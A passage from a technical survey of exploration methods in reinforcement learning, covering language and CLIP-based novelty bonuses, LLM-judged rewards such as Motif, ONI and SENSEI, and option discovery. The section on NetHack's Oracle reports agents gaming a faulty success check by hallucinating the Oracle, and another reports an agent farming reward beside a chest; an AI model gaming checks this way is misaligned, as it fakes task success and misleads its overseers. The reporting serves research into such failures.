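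L-NovelD did about as well with identifiers as with text, while L-AMIGo did significantly better with text, by 0.20, or 32%. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping states. This explanation fits L-NovelD better than L-AMIGo. Subtracting 0.20 from L-AMIGo's overall score leaves about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for plain AMIGo, so L-AMIGo kept only around a quarter of its gain over AMIGo when it used identifiers. One likely reason is that L-AMIGo's student has to carry out the goals. If it has learned to go to the yellow door, the wording can help it go to the red one.

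Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, ran a complementary test that kept the captions but changed which states they grouped together. Their agents had a first-person view of Playroom, a simulated house full of toys and furniture, where they had to lift an object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a teddy bear or rubber duck. A language oracle, an annotator with access to the simulator's internal data, produced captions such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed."

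The researchers first compared RND on images with RND on these captions. With captions, agents learned the lifting task 33% faster, and they had solved the putting task by the time the image agents began to make progress. They then trained a network to predict the oracle's caption from the image, and rewarded the agent for its error:

b = −log p(caption | image)

For the control, the researchers replaced the real captions with shuffled ones. A fixed random network turned each image into a single number, and they divided the range of numbers into intervals and assigned a caption to each. They chose the interval widths so that every caption appeared about as often as before, but each caption now stood for images to which the network gave similar numbers.

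Agents with real captions did better than those with shuffled captions. The agents with shuffled captions still learned to lift objects faster than RND agents did with images, but they failed on the putting and finding tasks. So even a poor grouping helped on lifting, the easiest task, but the harder tasks needed groups that reflected what was happening in the room. The control isn't perfect, because this bonus also depends on how hard the captions are to predict, which shuffling may change.

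### Pretrained networks instead of captions

An oracle is easy to build in a simulator but not for a real kitchen, so Tam and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of captioned images. The best known is CLIP, which learns to give an image and its caption similar representations. Its image encoder needs no text after training, but its representations still reflect what people mention in captions.

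They used these representations in a simplified version of Never Give Up, a method that gives the agent a larger bonus the further a state lies from its nearest neighbours in the current episode. The standard version measures this distance in features learned by predicting actions. Replacing those features with pretrained ones improved sample efficiency (agents needed less experience to learn) by 50–70% on lifting and putting and by 18–38% on finding. In Playroom, image representations worked about as well as representations of the oracle's captions. Nearly all of these agents learned to look at and hold objects within 40,000 training updates, while the standard agent needed at least 60,000 to do so as often.

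Two other tests support the idea that training on captions made the difference. Pretrained, frozen action-prediction features were no better than ordinary ones, so keeping the features fixed isn't enough. Features from a network trained to name the main object in a picture helped with lifting and putting but made finding harder. Tam and colleagues suggest this is because searching the house involves scenes with many objects.

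Agents also explored a simulated city without any task. The table shows how many squares of a 1,024-square grid the agents reached in an episode, though some squares were unreachable. The rows for images and captions use a smaller network similar to CLIP, which did slightly better than CLIP.

| What the bonus compared | Squares reached |
|---|---|
| No bonus, random actions | 60 |
| Features learned by predicting actions | 83 |
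| Features learned by naming objects | 111 |
| Pretrained representations of images | 162 |
| Pretrained representations of oracle captions | 241 |
| Agent's coordinates | 346 |
| Square the agent was in | 539 |

Pretrained image representations nearly doubled the coverage of the standard method, and the oracle's captions nearly tripled it. However, captions like "You are looking at a fire hydrant in a park" could apply to many places, and rewarding new positions directly worked much better. As in MiniHack, it was right to count positions when the agent only had to travel.

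### CLIP in a world of coloured squares

Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022), in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, tried CLIP in MiniGrid, which looks nothing like the photographs it learned from. They took the RIDE bonus, which rewards changes in a learned representation, and used CLIP's image representation instead:

b = ‖CLIP(s′) − CLIP(s)‖ / √Nₑ(s′)

With images as input, this method, called FoMoRL, did better than RIDE on six of nine tasks. It scored 0.90 on the small KeyCorridor and 0.96 on an obstructed maze, while RIDE scored 0 on both. Neither method learned to cross chains of 10 or 12 large rooms. Gupta and colleagues found that the FoMoRL agent collected its bonus by moving from cell to cell within its limited view, which used up most of the episode. The agent was still exploring at a low level, despite the pretrained representation. When they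 computed the bonus from an image of the whole grid but kept the agent's own view limited, the scores on the room chains rose to 0.63 and 0.64.

The researchers also checked what CLIP could recognise in these images. For a picture with blue squares, it assigned 79% probability to a description mentioning blue squares and 20% to one mentioning green squares. It could tell objects apart by colour, number and shape, but it did not recognise a square as a door. FoMoRL's success in MiniGrid therefore shows that CLIP separates visually different objects well, but not that the agent was guided by knowledge of what doors and keys are for.

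In *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, Andres and Del Ser (2024) made the comparison fairer to RIDE by letting it use MiniGrid's compact tile codes. They also tested both methods without √Nₑ, the term that reduces the bonus for repeated visits within an episode. The table shows how many million steps the agents needed to learn the best policy when the bonus could use the whole grid.

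| Task | RIDE | RIDE without √Nₑ | FoMoRL | FoMoRL without √Nₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small rooms | 0.93 | 3.19 | 0.58 | 14.92 |
| 7 larger rooms | failed | failed | 2.80 | 11.89 |
| 12 large rooms | failed | failed | 4.06 | 25.32 |
| KeyCorridor, small | 2.07 | 5.27 | 5.13 | 7.12 |
| KeyCorridor, medium | 7.92 | 11.95 | 8.15 | failed |
| Obstructed maze | 29.02 | 24.76 | 16.53 | 15.54 |

FoMoRL's clearest advantage was in the chains of rooms, where the agent mainly has to travel and open doors. RIDE was faster in both versions of KeyCorridor, which require the agent to find and use a key. Andres and Del Ser suggest that a greater variety of objects helps RIDE learn good features, while CLIP's frozen features can't adapt. But the obstructed maze also has many objects, and FoMoRL was faster there. Without the episodic visit count, FoMoRL needed between 4 and 26 times as many steps in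 the chains of rooms. A pretrained representation can replace a learned one in this formula, sometimes with a large gain, but the formula still needs the visit count.

### Who supplies the abstraction?

An oracle annotator makes the comparison with plain novelty bonuses somewhat unfair, because the people who wrote the messages had already decided what was worth describing. BabyAI's messages mention doors, keys, balls and boxes, which are the objects that matter in the MiniGrid tasks. Mu and colleagues also edited MiniHack's messages, replacing all numbers with a placeholder, removing the random names of scrolls and pets, and limiting each task to 100 different messages. Without the placeholder, two flint stones and three flint stones would have produced different messages, and an agent could have earned a bonus for each new quantity.

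Mu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on an oracle and that L-AMIGo could not handle the full game of NetHack, which has an unlimited range of messages. The student has to match a goal word for word, so "approach the door" and "arrive at the door" would be separate goals.

The objection is weaker if an agent can learn the annotator from a modest number of examples. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives some idea of how many it needs. The method is a form of reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps towards a known goal. For example, an agent told to put a red ball next to a blue box gets a small bonus for going to the red ball. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction, and another learns from successful episodes which simple instructions are relevant to the larger one. If the agent completes the whole task, ELLA subtracts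 the bonuses from the final reward, so the agent gains nothing from a detour to collect them.

ELLA's completion classifier is in effect a learned annotator. Mirchandani and colleagues normally trained it on 15,000 labelled episodes for each type of simple task, which made it 99% accurate. In a test on one BabyAI task, 2,000 examples worked just as well, but performance declined with 500, and with 100 the classifier was only 66% accurate and the agent failed to learn properly. People could feasibly label 2,000 examples, but here an automated expert inside the game generated them, so the labels still came from an oracle. The relevance classifier also needs some early successes to learn from. Mu and colleagues point out that random exploration never succeeds in most of their tasks, in which case ELLA amounts to giving a fixed reward for every message, an approach that failed in their tests.

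*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes an annotator that learns to caption the change between two consecutive images. The paper reports that in a household grid world, the captions were accurate even in situations outside the annotator's limited training data. But the annotator learned from the recorded behaviour of already trained agents, and its input included the agent's inventory and a list of nearby objects as well as the images. A robot would have to work out its inventory and the nearby objects for itself.

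Pretrained models avoid the need for labels, but their descriptions are less reliable. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) reports that vision-language models often describe the same object inconsistently from different viewpoints. An agent rewarded for new descriptions could then earn bonuses by walking around a mug that the model called a cup from one side and a jar from the other, and the benefit of using one sentence for many states would be lost.

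The agent can also write its own descriptions. *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to predict in words what it will see after its next action. A small additional network translates the model's internal representation of this prediction into image features, and the bonus is the distance between those features and the features of the actual next image. The bonus rewards surprise instead of new descriptions, and it needs no external annotator.

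In their sparse-reward tests, the bonus raised the success rate in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 61% to 74%, but the average score over all five environments rose only from 0.76 to 0.80. The model already did well on most of these tasks without the bonus, so they are not a hard test of exploration. Li and colleagues also had to reset the small network whenever its error stopped changing, because it learned to match the image features so quickly that the bonus otherwise disappeared early in training.

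### New descriptions that don't matter

Even a perfect annotator doesn't identify which descriptions are useful. In KeyCorridor, L-NovelD's novelty for "put the key next to the ball" stayed high throughout training because agents so rarely did it, although the task doesn't require it. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that an agent rewarded for new descriptions may keep producing ones no person would care about, such as every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. The MiniHack agents that tried useless commands to collect their messages had the same problem.

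A recent robotics experiment shows that recognising novelty can be very different from learning a new task. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) used RND to measure novelty for a robot controller built on a pretrained vision-language model. The RND predictor took the model's output and the robot's state as input, and was fitted on tasks the robot could already do. When episodes of those tasks were compared with episodes of tasks at which the robot had never succeeded, the predictor gave the unsolved task the higher novelty score in 82–84% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. When it instead used features from the part of the network that produces the robot's actions, it could not separate the two groups within a pool of 90 tasks.

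Yardımcı then trained the robot on that pool, once with a novelty bonus and once without. The bonus didn't improve results on the tasks where the robot had no success at the start. The experiment could easily have missed a small improvement, because it had only one run of each kind and a bonus set to average a tenth of the reward for one success over an episode.

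## Rewards from a language model's judgment of progress

A person making an omelet knows that cracking an egg helps and switching on a hallway lamp doesn't, even if both are new. Language models learn some of this knowledge from text, so researchers began using them to decide which events to reward. The reward then depends mainly on whether an event looks useful or interesting, and a secondary novelty term keeps the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly.

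### Motif: from preferences to a reward

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built such a reward for the full game of NetHack. The game shows a message on about 10–20% of screens, and Motif treats these messages as captions. It has three stages:

1. Ordinary agents, trained for a billion steps to raise the game score, supply about ten million screens from different points in their training. The language model Llama 2 reads half a million pairs of messages from these screens and picks the one that suggests better play, or neither.
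2. A small network, the reward model, learns to give each message a score r that reproduces these choices.
3. A new agent trains on the scores, either alone or together with the task's own reward.

The second stage assumes that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

For example, if "The door opens." scored 1.5 and "It's solid stone." scored −0.5, the language model should pick the door message 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the language model's choices. When the language model picks neither message, training moves their scores closer together.

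The researchers then put the scores on a standard scale and compute the bonus as

b = 1[r ≥ ε] · r / Nₑ³

where Nₑ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold ε is the median score, so the lower half of the scores earn nothing. This removes some of the noise in the language model's choices.

Dividing the reward by the cube of the message's count leaves little reward for repetition. A second "The door opens." earns an eighth of the first and a third earns a twenty-seventh, so endless repeats would bring the total to only 1.2 times the first reward. With the usual 1/√N, a hundred occurrences would bring it to 18.6 times. But the count resets with each episode, and Motif has no global count, so opening a door for the first time in an episode earns as much late in training as at the start.

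Motif still needs the count. When Klissarov and colleagues removed it, the agent got stuck in endless loops. The language model had favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agent's action set did not let it use them.

The highest-scoring messages included "You find a hidden door.", "You descend the stairs." and several about killing monsters. Many of these events matter because of what tends to follow. A novelty bonus rewards reaching the new room behind a door, and the learning algorithm has to link that reward back to opening the door. Motif rewards opening the door itself, so the reward comes sooner. The scores are far from perfect. "It's a wall." also scored near the top, and the language model tended to rate longer messages higher.

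### Results on full NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on the game score, on reaching the second, third or fourth dungeon level, and on finding the Oracle, a character who lives deeper in the dungeon. The score rewards the agent fairly often, while the other tasks give a reward only on success.

An agent trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The standard prompt included instructions for the language model to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, which all raise the score. Without these hints, the agent still did well, but clearly less well.

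The novelty bonuses RND, NovelD and E3B helped much less. None significantly improved the score over training on the task's reward alone or made meaningful progress towards the Oracle, even after the researchers tried several weights for each. RND never succeeded at the third- and fourth-level tasks, while Motif made substantial progress. However, RND ended up ahead of Motif on the easiest task, which was to reach the second level, and some of the other comparison methods helped on the fourth-level task when the agent also received the task's reward.

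One of those comparison methods gave every message the same reward of 1, without using a language model, and was not competitive with Motif. Mu and colleagues had a similar result in smaller games when they gave a fixed reward for every message. So rewarding text instead of places doesn't explain Motif's advantage by itself, and it matters which messages earn the reward.

Agents trained on the score rushed down the dungeon, where stronger monsters killed them, while those trained on Motif's reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The score gives agents a reason to kill their own pet. Score-trained agents did so 99% of the time, compared with 33% for Motif, though Motif's figure varied widely between runs.

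Adding a sentence to the prompt changed this behaviour. Compared with the prompt without hints, asking for gold led to 106% more gold, asking for combat led to 150% more kills, and asking for descent led to 17% more descents. The combat version also rewarded attacks on the pet, which the standard version had ranked among the worst events.

### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

When Klissarov and colleagues combined Motif's reward with the task's reward, about 30% of attempts at the Oracle task succeeded. No earlier method had made progress on it without human demonstrations. But the successful agents almost never left the first level, even though the Oracle lives below the fifth.

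The program that checks for success only looks at whether the Oracle's symbol appears next to the agent. Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the work, describes in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* how the agent exploited this:

1. It stays on the first level, often for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which causes hallucinations. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as random other characters.
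3. It lets another monster come close and, instead of fighting, tries to survive beside it.
4. The monster's appearance eventually changes to that of the Oracle, and the program declares the task complete.

Agents trained on the task's reward alone learned nothing, and agents trained on Motif's reward alone played sensibly but never found the Oracle. Agents cheated only when trained on the sum of the two rewards, a result the researchers call misalignment by composition. The task's success check was faulty from the start, but agents trained on the task's reward alone were too weak to find the fault. With Motif's reward added, they learned to survive and fight well enough to find it.

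To answer the objection that Motif had not solved the task, the researchers changed the check so that success no longer counted during a hallucination. Motif still found the real Oracle, but less often. They also reworded the original prompt without changing its meaning much, and the agent then went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle even under the faulty check. The rewording did not significantly change the game score. D'Oro concludes that engineers may find it hard to predict which behaviour a given prompt will produce. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that used hallucinations to fake success among its 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour.

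### Labelling messages during training

Motif is also limited in practice because it needs a varied collection of messages before training starts. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs from agents trained on the game score, which took a billion extra steps. In a game with only a sparse reward, there may be no such agents to collect messages from.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed this stage. Its system, ONI, labels the agent's own messages while the agent learns. A separate machine runs the language model, and the agent keeps playing without waiting for the labels. The model labels newly seen messages first. ONI kept about 80–95% of its normal speed of around 32,000 game steps per second.

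The researchers tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

| Variant | What the language model provides | How the reward treats other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | "Helpful" or "unhelpful" for each message, stored in a table | 0 until the message has a label |
| Classification | The same labels | A network predicts whether the message is helpful |
| Ranking | A preference between two messages | A network predicts a score, as in Motif |

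All three divide the reward by Nₑ³, as Motif does.

Over two billion steps, a language model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations. On a slower processor, the share was often no more than 0.02%. So few labels can be enough because most screens have no message and common messages recur constantly. Using four processors instead of one produced many more labels but no significant improvement. With only 1% of the labels, the retrieval version did much worse, but the classification version did about as well as before because its network could judge unlabelled messages.

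With five runs per method, the classification version matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did worse on the Oracle task. That task still used the faulty check, so the gap may not reflect a difference in exploration. Retrieval came close to classification, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the early game has too few kinds of message for scoring them more finely to help.

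They also trained agents without any task reward and measured experience level, dungeon depth, gold and the number of different places visited. All three versions made progress on every measure, and classification beat Motif on three of the four. In this test, Motif still had the advantage of using messages from agents trained on the score.

The ranking version depended heavily on which pairs the language model compared. The agent failed to learn when Zheng and colleagues stored each message only once, but keeping the duplicates solved the problem. Without duplicates, the blank message, which appears on most screens, came up in very few comparisons, and they suspect the reward model never learned to score it reliably.

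### How much does the language model add?

In the same tests, a much simpler method matched or came close to Motif and ONI on the main tasks when it used the same episodic count. Without the count, it never succeeded on the three sparse tasks. The method adapts a proposal by Du and colleagues to reward an agent when the caption of its current state resembles a goal, as measured by a language model. Running the language model would have been too slow for billions of steps, so Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a sum of ready-made word vectors. Their goal was one sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs.

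On these tasks, a person's one-sentence description of good play and a limit on repetition may account for much of the gain. To test whether the two methods differ, the researchers trained some agents to collect gold without killing monsters, and others to kill monsters without collecting gold. The word-vector method produced nearly identical agents, because the two instructions contain much the same words. ONI's retrieval version produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on fighting. The comparison somewhat favours ONI, because its prompts also included examples labelled to suit each goal, but it does show that ONI can distinguish opposite goals described in similar words, which adding up word vectors cannot do.

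### SENSEI: interesting first, then uncertain

ONI and Motif need a game that provides text descriptions. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) uses images instead. It asks GPT-4 which of two images from the environment is more interesting, then fits a reward model to the answers, as in Motif. The images came from an agent that had explored for 500,000 steps in MiniHack or a million in Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk.

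The SENSEI agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to and how interesting the resulting states will be. Because images rarely repeat exactly, SENSEI can't divide by a count. Instead, several small networks predict the next state, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The bonus combines the two:

b = α · interest + β · disagreement

The weights change when the agent reaches a state that is interesting by the standards of its recent experience:

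| Environment | States that count as interesting | α and β before reaching one | α and β once there |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyRoom | Top 10% | 1 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 1 |
| KeyChest | Top 10% | 1 and 0.05 | 0.25 and 1 |
| Robodesk | Top 25% | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 1 |

An agent in an empty part of the room therefore heads for the key. Once it is close, it gets most of its bonus for trying actions whose results it can't yet predict, such as picking up the key.

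KeyRoom here is a large version of the key-and-door task from the earlier MiniHack tests. In KeyChest, the agent has to find a key and use it to open a chest in a maze of rooms. On average across ten runs of 500,000 steps without task reward, SENSEI picked up keys, opened locked doors and completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore, an agent rewarded only for disagreement.

An agent rewarded only for interest did worse than SENSEI at completing the tasks. In KeyChest, it often carried the key to the chest and then stayed there. Standing beside the chest with the key earned a high reward at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode. It was reasonable for the language model to rate that position as interesting, but the reward gave the agent no incentive to open the chest.

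Agents that started from the world model SENSEI learned during exploration also learned both tasks faster than agents that started from Plan2Explore's model or from nothing. In KeyRoom, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues put SENSEI's advantage at roughly a factor of 100. That comparison excludes the million steps SENSEI had already used to collect images and explore. With those steps included, SENSEI would still be ahead, but by much less.

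In Robodesk, SENSEI interacted with most objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND did, averaged over three runs. Plan2Explore mostly stretched out the arm, and RND mostly moved it around the middle of the desk and hit buttons. SENSEI didn't need a contact count like that of Liu and colleagues, but it did need a hand-written rule about interesting states to select the pairs that GPT-4 compared, so that the set would contain enough contrast. When the researchers also used this rule to replace GPT-4's choices, the agent interacted with objects even more, which suggests that GPT-4's judgments were noisy.

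### Adding the two rewards together

Sancaktar and colleagues also tried fixed weights for interest and disagreement in Robodesk. None of the six combinations did as well as switching, and the results depended strongly on the weights. When interest had a large weight, the agent mostly stayed with the drawer, the buttons and one block.

Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, simply added the terms in MiniGrid's DoorKey task:

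r⁺ = r + β₁ · novelty + β₂ · rating

A network compresses each state into a probability distribution, and the novelty term grows as that distribution gets further from a standard one. The language model Llama 3.2 receives the task and a list of the objects in view, and rates from 0 to 10 how much the new state helps with the task.

Quadros and colleagues report that agents trained with both rewards learned faster and more steadily, with average rewards of about 0.3–0.4 compared with 0.2–0.3 for novelty alone. But they ran each version only three times. One combined run almost failed, one novelty-only run failed completely, and the best run used novelty alone. They also don't show results for the language model's rating by itself, so the experiment can't establish that the two rewards complement each other. The formula also doesn't reduce the rating when the agent returns to a state, so an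 agent could keep collecting it by staying near the key.

### Asking for exploration in the prompt

If a language model can recognise progress, it might also recognise repetition, which would make the count unnecessary. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested this in NetHack in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They showed the language model two sequences of observations instead of two single messages and steered it away from highly repetitive sequences. The resulting reward worked about as well as Motif's reward combined with the count.

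The prompt could replace the count only if the language model kept labelling as the agent learned and the reward model had some memory of the episode. When the researchers collected all the preferences before training, performance collapsed. They suggest this was because the agent's behaviour changes so often during training. Old comparisons may be a poor guide to the sequences that a later agent produces. Performance was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation. From a single "The door opens." message, the reward model can't tell whether the agent has just opened its first door or has been repeatedly opening and closing the same one.

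### Captions and knowledge of the game

All these methods depend on what the language model has learned about the environment. Llama 2 could describe NetHack's history, rules and goal, but an older model, FLAN-T5, misidentified it as a first-person shooter. The largest version of Llama 2 produced better rewards than the smaller ones, whereas Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. A small newer model seems to have learned enough to judge simple events in a famous game.

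Language models judge progress less well when the rules are unfamiliar. In the word game Wordle, a language model's preferences matched the value of each position almost perfectly, but they had very little to do with good play once Klissarov and colleagues (2024) changed the meaning of the colours. Similarly, in a simulated task where a robot had to sweep an object into a hole, the reward from an image-reading model led to success only 15% of the time. Training the model on about 100 images of the task, captioned by GPT-4o, brought a large improvement.

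However, the language model doesn't need to be able to play the game. In the same study, language models never correctly predicted the next NetHack observation, and GPT-4o did poorly when it chose the actions itself. Comparing two outcomes is easier, and the reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to reach the better one. This also lets people specify separate skills in words, as in *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2025).

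Motif and ONI depend on good captions, as do bonuses for new descriptions. SENSEI uses images instead, but an image can hide the important object or mislead the model. In Robodesk, GPT-4 gave the same answer from two camera angles for only 70% of the image pairs, and Sancaktar and colleagues discarded the rest. At the prices they report, labelling both views of 200,000 pairs cost about $1,200. In MiniHack, GPT-4 sometimes refused to compare the images, possibly because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so they replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

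## Turning novel events into reusable skills

Most of the bonuses described so far, whether from visit counts or a language model, train a single policy. Suppose a novelty bonus gets the agent in the example house to turn on the stove. Once the bonus fades, nothing reinforces the behaviour unless the agent has also earned task reward by cooking, and training on newer bonuses can overwrite it. The agent may then have to relearn how to use the stove when the task requires it.

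An early remedy, from Singh, Barto and Chentanez in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, was to store each interesting event as a skill with a reward of its own. Their agent explored a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The first time the agent caused a particular change in light or sound, the algorithm created a skill for causing it again. The agent's intrinsic reward for the event was

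b = τ·(1 − P)

where P is the probability of the event as predicted by the skill's own model, and τ is a constant. As the agent practised, P rose and the reward faded. But this fading reward only affected what the agent chose to do next. The skill itself trained on a separate, fixed value for reaching its event, so it remained available after the agent had become "bored", as Singh and colleagues put it.

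The monkey cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. Making this happen from scratch took 14 basic actions. The agent learned to control the light first and the monkey last, and it learned the harder skills fairly quickly once it had the easier ones. However, people had decided in advance that changes in light and sound were the interesting events.

### Options

The formal name for such a skill is an option. It has three parts, written (I, π, β):

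- I is the set of states in which the option can start.
- π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs.
- β(s) is the probability that the option ends in state s.

For a stove option, the initiation set I could contain every square from which the agent can walk to the stove, π would move the agent there and turn the knob, and β would be 1 when the burner is lit and 0 otherwise. If an option has a subgoal, β can also serve as its reward. Lighting the burner then still earns a reward of 1 on the thousandth success. Once β is fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can train π, so the main problem is to find good subgoals.

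Options also shorten the search for a reward. An agent choosing at random has practically no chance of finding a single correct sequence of twenty basic actions. But if it had ten reliable options and needed only four of them in the right order, it would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts.

### Doorways as subgoals

Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, used as subgoals what they called access states, which lead to a region that is otherwise hard to reach. A doorway is one example, and finishing a tool can be another if it makes new activities possible.

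They defined the novelty of a group of states as 1/√n̄, where n̄ is the average number of recent visits to each. The relative novelty of a state is the novelty of the states that follow it (including itself) divided by the novelty of those that came before:

relative novelty = √(n̄ before / n̄ after)

If the agent has visited the previous seven squares nine times each on average and the next ones once, the score is 3. The algorithm resets the counts regularly, for instance at the start of each episode, because a doorway should score highly even if the agent has often used it.

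A single score is unreliable. During random walks through two connected rooms, the doorway scored above 2 on only 7.1% of visits, compared with 0.56% for other squares. The algorithm therefore accepts a state as a subgoal only when enough of its scores are high. Şimşek and Barto assumed that a false subgoal is 100 times as bad as a missed one and that ordinary states are 100 times as common as access states. With those settings, a state visited 100 times needs at least seven high scores, which is about what a doorway would average, while an ordinary square would average fewer than one.

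The algorithm then creates an option for reaching the subgoal from the states that recently led to it. It never uses the task's reward, so it can build options before the agent first succeeds. In the two-room grid, it found the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, though the researchers had also used that grid to set the thresholds. In a six-room grid, it produced about 15 subgoals per run. Only 30% were doorways, and another 24% were one step from a doorway. The agent still learned much faster than it did without options.

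### Skill graphs

The 2004 algorithm needs to recognise individual states, which is difficult when the agent sees images. Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World*, used pseudo-counts instead and connected the resulting options in a graph. Each node is the set of states where one option ends. Each edge carries the estimated probability that the agent can get from one node to the next by running a single option. The graph grows as follows:

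1. The agent picks a node from which further exploration promises the most novelty and task reward.
2. It plans a route to that node and runs the options along the way.
3. From there, it follows a separate policy that seeks novelty.
4. If the most novel state it meets is more than one standard deviation above the average novelty so far, that state becomes the subgoal of a new option and a new node.

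New nodes come from trips that start at existing ones, so the graph spreads outward into unfamiliar territory. A new option rarely works at first, so a planner would normally avoid it. To encourage practice, the algorithm adds a count-based bonus of c/√(N + 1) to the option's estimated chance of success, where N is the number of attempts and c is a constant.

In Sokoban, the agent used planning to reach a position with two of the three boxes in place and found the complete solution by exploring from there. It also learned faster than an agent with only a novelty bonus in MiniGrid's DoorKey and KeyCorridor. When Bagaria and colleagues turned off planning, the agent failed to solve KeyCorridor. They acknowledge that each option tries to reproduce the whole state, which may be unnecessary or even impossible in a more complex environment.

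### Planning over abstract states

People can get around this weakness by deciding which parts of the state matter. In *Hierarchy-Driven Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Keramati and colleagues (2018) gave their agent a function that reduced each state of Montezuma's Revenge to its important parts. The agent planned a route to an abstract state it had visited fewer than 100 times, took five random actions there, and recorded which other abstract states it reached. It then trained a separate sub-policy for each transition it had found.

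The agent permanently stored each sub-policy that worked in 90% of attempts, and tried the stored ones on every new transition before training another. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent stayed in the target state for three steps, so falling through it didn't count. If a transition proved impossible to learn, such as jumping to the middle of a gap, the agent tried a more distant target, such as the far side.

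Over four runs, this agent beat the previous best score for methods without human demonstrations in under a billion frames. It also did better than an agent that received a count-based bonus on the same abstract states. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a good abstraction alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparison supports learning and planning with sub-policies over relying on a bonus alone, although the two agents also used different learning algorithms.

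### Keeping only the features that were new

*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) introduces a way to choose the relevant parts of the state automatically. Suppose an agent in KeyCorridor unlocks the locked door for the first time while two of five ordinary doors are open. If the subgoal is that exact state, the option succeeds only when the same two doors are open and the agent is on the same square. The five ordinary doors alone have 32 combinations, and each would need its own option, even though unlocking the door is the same skill every time.

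The new method starts with the same kind of novelty spike as the skill graph, but builds a narrower subgoal from it:

1. **Find the spike.** After each exploratory trip, the algorithm takes the most novel state, provided it is at least one standard deviation above the running average. It also picks one or more of the least novel states from the same trip for comparison.
2. **List the candidate features.** A computer vision program divides the image into objects, such as the agent, the key and each door.
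3. **Attribute the novelty.** The algorithm estimates how much each object contributed to the spike and keeps only the main contributors.
4. **Build a classifier.** The classifier outputs 1 if those parts of the image match the novel state, and ignores everything else.
5. **Train an option.** The option earns a reward of 1 whenever the classifier outputs 1.

In the simpler games, the third step replaces one object at a time with its appearance in the less novel state, then measures novelty again. The figures below are invented for the door example, except for the 0.1 threshold, which comes from the paper.

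| Object reset | Novelty afterwards | Drop | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | |
| Locked door | 0.35 | 0.55 | yes |
| Agent | 0.85 | 0.05 | no |
| An ordinary door | 0.88 | 0.02 | no |

The resulting option succeeds whenever the locked door is open, no matter where the agent is or what state the other doors are in. In KeyCorridor, one subgoal the method found was to be in the locked room with the ball, regardless of where the key was or whether the door was open.

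Resetting one object at a time can fail when two changes are each enough to make the image novel. Suppose the key has disappeared from the floor and appeared in the inventory, and either change alone would raise novelty by 0.8. Resetting only one leaves the novelty unchanged, so the method would discard both. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers therefore approximate Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. In the key example, each change adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 0.4.

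A single network learns all the options. Its input includes the image patches that define the current subgoal, with the rest of the image blanked out. After each episode, the algorithm also takes five subgoals that the agent reached, even by accident, and trains the network as if the agent had been aiming for them.

### Results against exact matching

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in KeyCorridor, VisualTaxi and Montezuma's Revenge. In VisualTaxi, the agent must pick up a passenger on a 10-by-10 grid and deliver them to one of eight destinations. They compared the method with a standard agent, the same kind of agent with a novelty bonus, and a version called Pixel Equality, which finds subgoals in the same way but counts one as reached only when the whole image matches.

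Over five runs, the new method had the best final performance in all three games. Pixel Equality did better than the novelty bonus in KeyCorridor but worse in the other two games, where it failed to learn options it could reuse in different situations.

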